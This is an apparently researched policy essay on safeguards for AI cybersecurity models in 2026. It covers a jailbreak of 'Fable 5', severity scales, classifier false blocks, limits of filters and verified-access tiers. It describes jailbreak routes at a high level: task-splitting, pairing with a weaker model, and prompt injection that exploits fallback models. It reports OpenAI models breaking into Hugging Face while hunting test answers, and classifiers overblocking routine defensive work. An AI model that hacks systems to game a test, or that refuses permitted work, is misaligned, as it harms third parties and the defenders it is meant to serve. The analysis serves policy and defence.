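Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. She says the researchers took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing patches. Such a script has to try to trigger the flaw the patch is meant to fix, so it may look much like a demonstration of an attack. She concludes that nobody could remove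 this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes.

The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself and had reason to want a reassuring result, but the named models are public, so others could repeat the tests. No one has published evidence that the bypass opened the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, the controls kept nothing from China. Sacks himself argued in July that it was pointless to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform.

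Still, the government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 did something its classifiers should have blocked, and outsiders discovered this within days. Anthropic's first statement also made the findings sound less serious than its later one, which mentioned the exploit demonstration. Moussouris writes that the researchers used some new code with deliberately planted flaws, so not everything the model found was already known.

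The process drew criticism as well. Reuters cites an export control expert who said that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the power covers models accessed over the internet, since nothing is exported in the usual sense. According to S&P Global (2026), a department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

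The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier does stop the behaviour, so Moussouris overstated her case when she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix it, but she was right about the drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

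### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the June dispute came from the lack of an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. The government cared that a safeguard had failed, while Anthropic cared about what the failure gave to attackers. The company has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

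- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

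According to Anthropic, other models could do everything Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so the finding would probably rate CJS-0. That rating would have settled the June argument in the company's favour, which is a reason for governments to examine the first score closely. The scale also has the same weakness as the uplift rule. If two equally dangerous models are both easy to jailbreak, each jailbreak could score zero because the other model exists. A shared scale is still better than arguing over the word "serious", and the developers and governments using it could add a limit on what all models together make possible.

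### How the restrictions loosened

Anthropic changed its safeguards repeatedly over the next five months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Fable 5 | New classifier, with more false blocks in routine coding |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | About 85% fewer interventions expected than on Fable 5 |
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology blocks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer false blocks in cybersecurity than on Fable 5 |
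| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than on Fable 5.1 |

Some of these reductions came from new rules. Opus 5's classifiers let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs (binaries). Anthropic explained in the launch announcement that attackers are more likely to work from binaries. That makes sense for commercial software, since usually only the owner has the source code, but it doesn't help with open-source programs, whose code attackers can also read. Fable 5.1 adopted the same permission for source code in September.

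Anthropic could also use a narrower margin on Opus 5 because the model, which was not deliberately trained on cyber tasks, was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The narrower margin made an obvious difference in ordinary programming. On the benchmark Frontier-Bench, thezvi reports, the classifiers triggered 42% of the time for Fable 5 and 5% for Opus 5, and they resisted attack about equally well.

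At launch, Fable 5 handed over most biology and chemistry requests, even innocent ones. Anthropic later narrowed this safety margin but kept the rule against dual-use content. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Anthropic could therefore remove most of the biology blocks while still withholding the dangerous subjects, whereas in cybersecurity it also had to start allowing a dual-use skill. This fits the idea that dangerous biology is easier to separate from harmless work than dangerous cybersecurity is.

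*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 in early testing. Penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research still trigger a handover. Two successive cuts of 60% would leave about a sixth of the original cybersecurity blocks, but this is only a rough estimate because the September figure covers false blocks and the November figure covers all blocks.

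A classifier may block fewer requests because it has become more accurate, because it misses more attacks, or because customers have stopped sending requests that they expect it to refuse. Anthropic maintains that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but outsiders would need to know the share of attacks that the classifier catches, as well as the number of requests it blocks, to weigh any loss of security against the drop in blocks.

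OpenAI and Google also withhold cyber skills selectively, and both offer less restricted models to approved defenders. According to thezvi, the classifiers on OpenAI's Sol model never triggered on Frontier-Bench. That is good for programmers, but the benchmark contains no attacks, so a classifier that misses attacks could get the same result.

### What a wrong block costs

Cyber safeguards can wrongly block work unrelated to security, as happened with Fable 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares it with Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, mechanical design and formal proofs, and according to paddo, none is about cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards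 intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Handing flagged requests to a fallback model can also create a security problem. When an AI agent reads a web page or a file, the text may contain hidden instructions that an attacker put there to hijack it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with its usual safeguards on. In one test, 64% of the requests went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifiers correctly flagged suspicious material, but this sent the most suspicious requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Blocking those requests outright would avoid the problem, but legitimate users would get more refusals.

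### What no classifier can guarantee

Anthropic doesn't expect to stop every jailbreak. In the invented example, the classifier misses 1% of harmful requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a request once will probably block similar ones. Repeated attempts also attract attention. Anthropic therefore aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect them before they are widely used, and it keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. The new classifier's 99% success rate applies to one known technique, so we can't infer much from it about the next one.

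An attacker can also divide harmful work into parts that look harmless. Reading code, explaining a crash and testing a patch are all legitimate tasks, and a classifier that judges them one at a time may approve every one. Checking the whole conversation and searching stored records for patterns across many requests both help, but not much if the attacker does part of the work elsewhere. According to paddo, testers at the company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours and could not get a working exploit from that model alone, but got four when they also used a second, weaker model.

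Theoretical work suggests that better engineering can't fully solve these problems. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible output, whether its meaning is permissible. The argument builds on a classic result in computer science, that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Because a model can write programs and follow instructions for transforming text, the same limit applies to judging its outputs. The paper also argues that someone with enough knowledge can assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones.

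Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that have much less computing power than the model they protect. Filters are normally like this because they have to check every request quickly and with little computation. The paper proves that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from harmless ones, although the model itself can interpret them. The proof relies on standard assumptions from cryptography, roughly that some problems take a minimum amount of computation to solve.

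Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a perfect filter, but they don't show how often a good one fails or what resources an attacker would need to beat it. A developer can also respond to the second result by checking stored conversations later, when speed matters less, with a more powerful model. This won't take back an answer the attacker already has, but it can help prevent further ones.

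Even a perfect filter could not determine from a request's text whether the sender has permission, so the developer has to find out who is asking in some other way.

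## Giving verified professionals the skill that others are denied

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates why a developer needs to know who is asking a question and why. In its example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system and has split that project into innocent-sounding questions.

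Either of them can claim to work at a hospital, so Wybitul wants evidence from outside the conversation that is harder to fake.

### Matching credentials to risk

His proposal is a form of verified access, which gives a skill to users whose identity and purpose somebody has checked and withholds it from others. It works in three steps:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
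2. A classifier decides whether the answer the model is producing belongs to one of those categories.
3. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials, and stops the answer if not.

Clearly harmful requests are refused no matter who sends them. Wybitul suggests starting with two levels of access. General programming and everyday questions would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks, users would need an organisational email address and the organisation's confirmation that they belong to it. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking.

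He leaves open how finely to divide the categories, how much proof each should need and how to avoid blocking harmless answers. He also accepts that verification requires users to give up some privacy and gives some people better access than others. For the classifier, he suggests a removable module inside the model that would reveal when the model was using restricted knowledge, but he did not build one.

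Wybitul expects his system to stop unverified users from assembling a harmful answer out of harmless parts, but that works only if the parts fall into a restricted category. The question about antibodies probably would, but much of finding a software flaw is general programming, which he would leave open to everyone. An affiliation is also better evidence of who someone is than of what they are doing. A bank's penetration tester, for example, has good reason to attack the bank's network but could also use the model to attack a hospital's.

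### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with organisations it chose itself, through Project Glasswing. The founding partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists up to $100 million in credits for members' use of Claude Mythos Preview. The 150 organisations that joined in June included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them.

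In June, Anthropic was still working on a formal process for choosing who got its strongest models. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is more than the public catalogue gained from all sources in the first ten months of the year, so presumably many were in the members' private code or awaiting disclosure. Denying everyone the skill would have prevented a lot of defensive work. But Anthropic wrote in October that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

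Other security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic opened it in April with a single level of access, and it covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, the company added the Mythos models, divided the programme into three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
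|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight software | Up to 25 | None |

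Individuals show a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work and promises to protect their accounts. Red Team applicants must also run background checks, use devices that the organisation controls and provide evidence of their expertise. A penetration testing firm, for example, can offer an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the American government.

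Every tier still prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that take a service offline. The biology safeguards also stay on, and life scientists have a separate verification programme. Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse. Organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work, but Anthropic would then have less evidence if somebody misused one of their accounts.

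Anthropic tested the tiers on Opus 5.5 with 50 simulated attack tasks from CyScenarioBench. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

This is good evidence that the two lower tiers differ in practice, and that Defense Access doesn't simply switch off the safeguards. The test covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the Defense tier wrongly blocks a defender. The safeguards didn't hinder anyone approved for Red Team Access on these tasks, so preventing misuse at that tier depends heavily on vetting.

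In April, about 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's strongest security model. By November, an independent researcher with a paid plan could apply to use Mythos 5.2 under the Defense tier's safeguards.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI started earlier and admitted more people. It announced its programme in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview.

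OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to one request at different levels of access. The user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

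The user then asks for a test against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for more closely vetted users, builds an attack tool and uses it to break into the test server. The request contains the site's address but no evidence that the user is allowed to attack it, so the vetting of the user has to substitute for permission from the site's owner.

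In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Blue gives users general models whose safeguards are adjusted for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red adds models specially trained for security, which can validate exploits and test systems. Individuals and organisations can apply for both. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, restricts them to approved purposes and requires legal statements about their work. In its May description of the programme, OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

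The difference between the tiers seems very large. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by TechRadar, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of security requests, the same model with Blue access complied with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied with 95.0%. TechRadar describes these as requests that defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for flaws, but the test more likely consisted mostly of high-risk requests, such as writing exploits, that OpenAI intends only the Red tier to allow. If TechRadar's description were right, Blue access would be nearly useless for the work it is meant to support.

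The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went only to a small group at first, as Shao reported.

Google offers vetted defenders its own Gemini 4 Argon. It also sells Claude through one of its cloud services, and members of Anthropic's programme who use Claude there have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and clients

Criminals can steal a verified account instead of inventing a jailbreak. To make this harder, OpenAI made phishing-resistant login compulsory in June for individuals using its least restricted models. This kind of login, such as a physical security key, doesn't work on a fake website, so an attacker can't trick the user into handing it over. Anthropic will require the same for Defense Access from December 15, and will stop accepting API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. These measures don't help much if an attacker already controls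 the user's computer.

Sharing is harder to prevent at the lowest tier. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a small company can't limit it to its security staff. But only members of the team named in the application may use Red Team Access. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the limit of 75, all of its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit.

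Insiders are a harder problem because they have passed the checks. An employee who misuses Red Team Access to attack a stranger's network sends much the same requests as a colleague with a client's permission. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But applicants confirm this when they join, and a dishonest employee can ignore the requirement later. Stored conversations might reveal the misuse, but possibly only after the attack.

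A developer could also ask users to register the systems they are allowed to test, and block attacks on anything else. OpenAI writes that it needs more confidence about which systems its users are targeting, and expects to broaden access as that confidence grows. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set. This should help when the model might otherwise exceed the limits set by an honest user, but not when the user lies about those limits.

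Vetting can't prevent a model from causing harm that an honest user never asked for. Nobody at OpenAI had asked its models to break into Hugging Face in July. The models were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI was giving them, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026).

The companies differ most on how security firms may use the models for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm uses its access to serve clients, and it doesn't yet accept products that let those clients give the model their own instructions. OpenAI lets approved partners build its security models into products for clients. This spreads the benefits to firms that would never apply for access, but OpenAI then has to rely on its partners to notice a malicious client.

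### Small firms, independent researchers and users abroad

Wybitul's starting proposal would exclude people who don't belong to a recognised organisation. Both companies accept individuals, but Anthropic admits them only to its lowest tier. An independent penetration tester therefore can't get Red Team Access, however skilled she is, whereas OpenAI will consider her for Daybreak Red.

Small testing firms have a better chance with Anthropic. A firm that has no accreditation and no credit for finding a catalogued flaw can still qualify if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Cost can be an obstacle, because Anthropic's programme requires a paid plan. OpenAI lets nonprofits and open-source maintainers apply for subsidised access.

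Anthropic had to suspend its models for everyone in June because the American government had banned all foreign nationals from using them and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. The new checks only partly solve this. A passport shows nationality, but a driving licence usually doesn't, and an organisation's administrator can add colleagues without a new application. If the government imposed the same ban again, Anthropic would probably still have to cut off many organisations entirely.

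Some foreign organisations may be refused access altogether. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whether an applicant might pass the skill on or whether a government might force the applicant to give others access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they may also exclude defenders in countries that Anthropic distrusts, who need to fix the same software as everyone else.

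Published requirements are better than lobbying because applicants can at least find out what to prepare. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Having outsiders verify users, as Wybitul suggests, would remove only part of that power, since the developer would still choose the categories and the credentials.

### Whether incident responders had a verified route in July

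When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its intruder, the company switched to an open-weight model. According to SecureWorld, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued afterwards that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards.

Taken literally, this was wrong. OpenAI's programme had existed since February, and by May it covered malware analysis, and the uses OpenAI described included incident investigation. Anthropic had opened its own programme in April, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. The uses named there were vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming (simulating an attacker to test an organisation's defences). The list did not include incident response, but it gave only examples.

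But in practice, Kelley had a point. Anthropic's programme did not cover Fable, one of the two models that had reportedly refused to help. A team that hadn't applied in advance would also have had to wait for approval. Even in early October, Anthropic aimed to reply within seven business days, while Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. OpenAI let Hugging Face into its programme only after the incident.

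Both companies have since made the route clearer. OpenAI listed incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue in August, and Anthropic listed it under Defense Access in October. Anthropic also added its strongest models to Defense Access and later cut the target time for a decision to two days. The incident may have sped up these changes, but it wasn't the only cause. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* had already set out a plan to offer Mythos-level skills to many more organisations through the verification programme.

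Two days is still too slow for a team that discovers an intruder on a Saturday. After approval, some plans also require an administrator to assign the access to particular staff, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Verified access therefore helps in an emergency only if the team has arranged and tested it beforehand.

It is also odd that incident responders need verified access. In July, Anthropic classed investigating a break-in as benign work that Fable 5's classifiers should allow for everyone. By offering verified users fewer interruptions in that work, the company in effect concedes that its classifiers still can't recognise it reliably.

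### A weaker model for everyone

A developer can avoid vetting people by giving everyone a less capable model. Claude Opus 5 comes close to this. Any user can search source code with it, but its classifiers block penetration testing and exploit writing. This suits programmers and open-source maintainers, who can check their own code without proving who they are or explaining what they do. It doesn't suit penetration testers, and it gives attackers the same ability to search open-source code.

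How much defenders lose without the restricted model depends on how much better it is. Pogorelec reports a test in which Anthropic's models tried to rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, so the gap for unknown flaws could be different.

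A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results on Firefox, even though Mozilla had been hardening the browser with Claude models all year. This suggests that the strongest model matters most for software that has already been searched thoroughly. The maintainer of a small program that nobody has scanned would probably find plenty of vulnerabilities with Opus.

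As a compromise, Anthropic also lets Enterprise customers scan code with the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, without joining the verification programme. They can do so only through Claude Security, a tool built for scanning and fixing code. This suits companies that want their software checked and don't need to attack anything. A dishonest customer could presumably still scan an open-source program that other people rely on.

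### An open-weight model in-house

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use it in any country and at any time without anyone's approval, and no provider can withdraw the model or read what the organisation sends it. This privacy matters to incident responders, whose logs may contain working passwords, and to testers whose clients forbid them to share data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep their records in cloud storage they control, which would meet part of this need. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's present arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their filters.

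But open-weight models are still less capable than the best hosted ones. Running them also takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, so this option mainly serves large companies and government agencies. Hugging Face and Kelley both recommend a self-hosted model as a backup for incident response. An organisation that searches a well-tested browser for new flaws may still need the strongest hosted model.

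Attackers have this option too, which limits what verified access can withhold from them. SecureWorld reports that ThreatDown, which sells security software, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertise them as free of guardrails. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, though, and most of those people may have harmless reasons.
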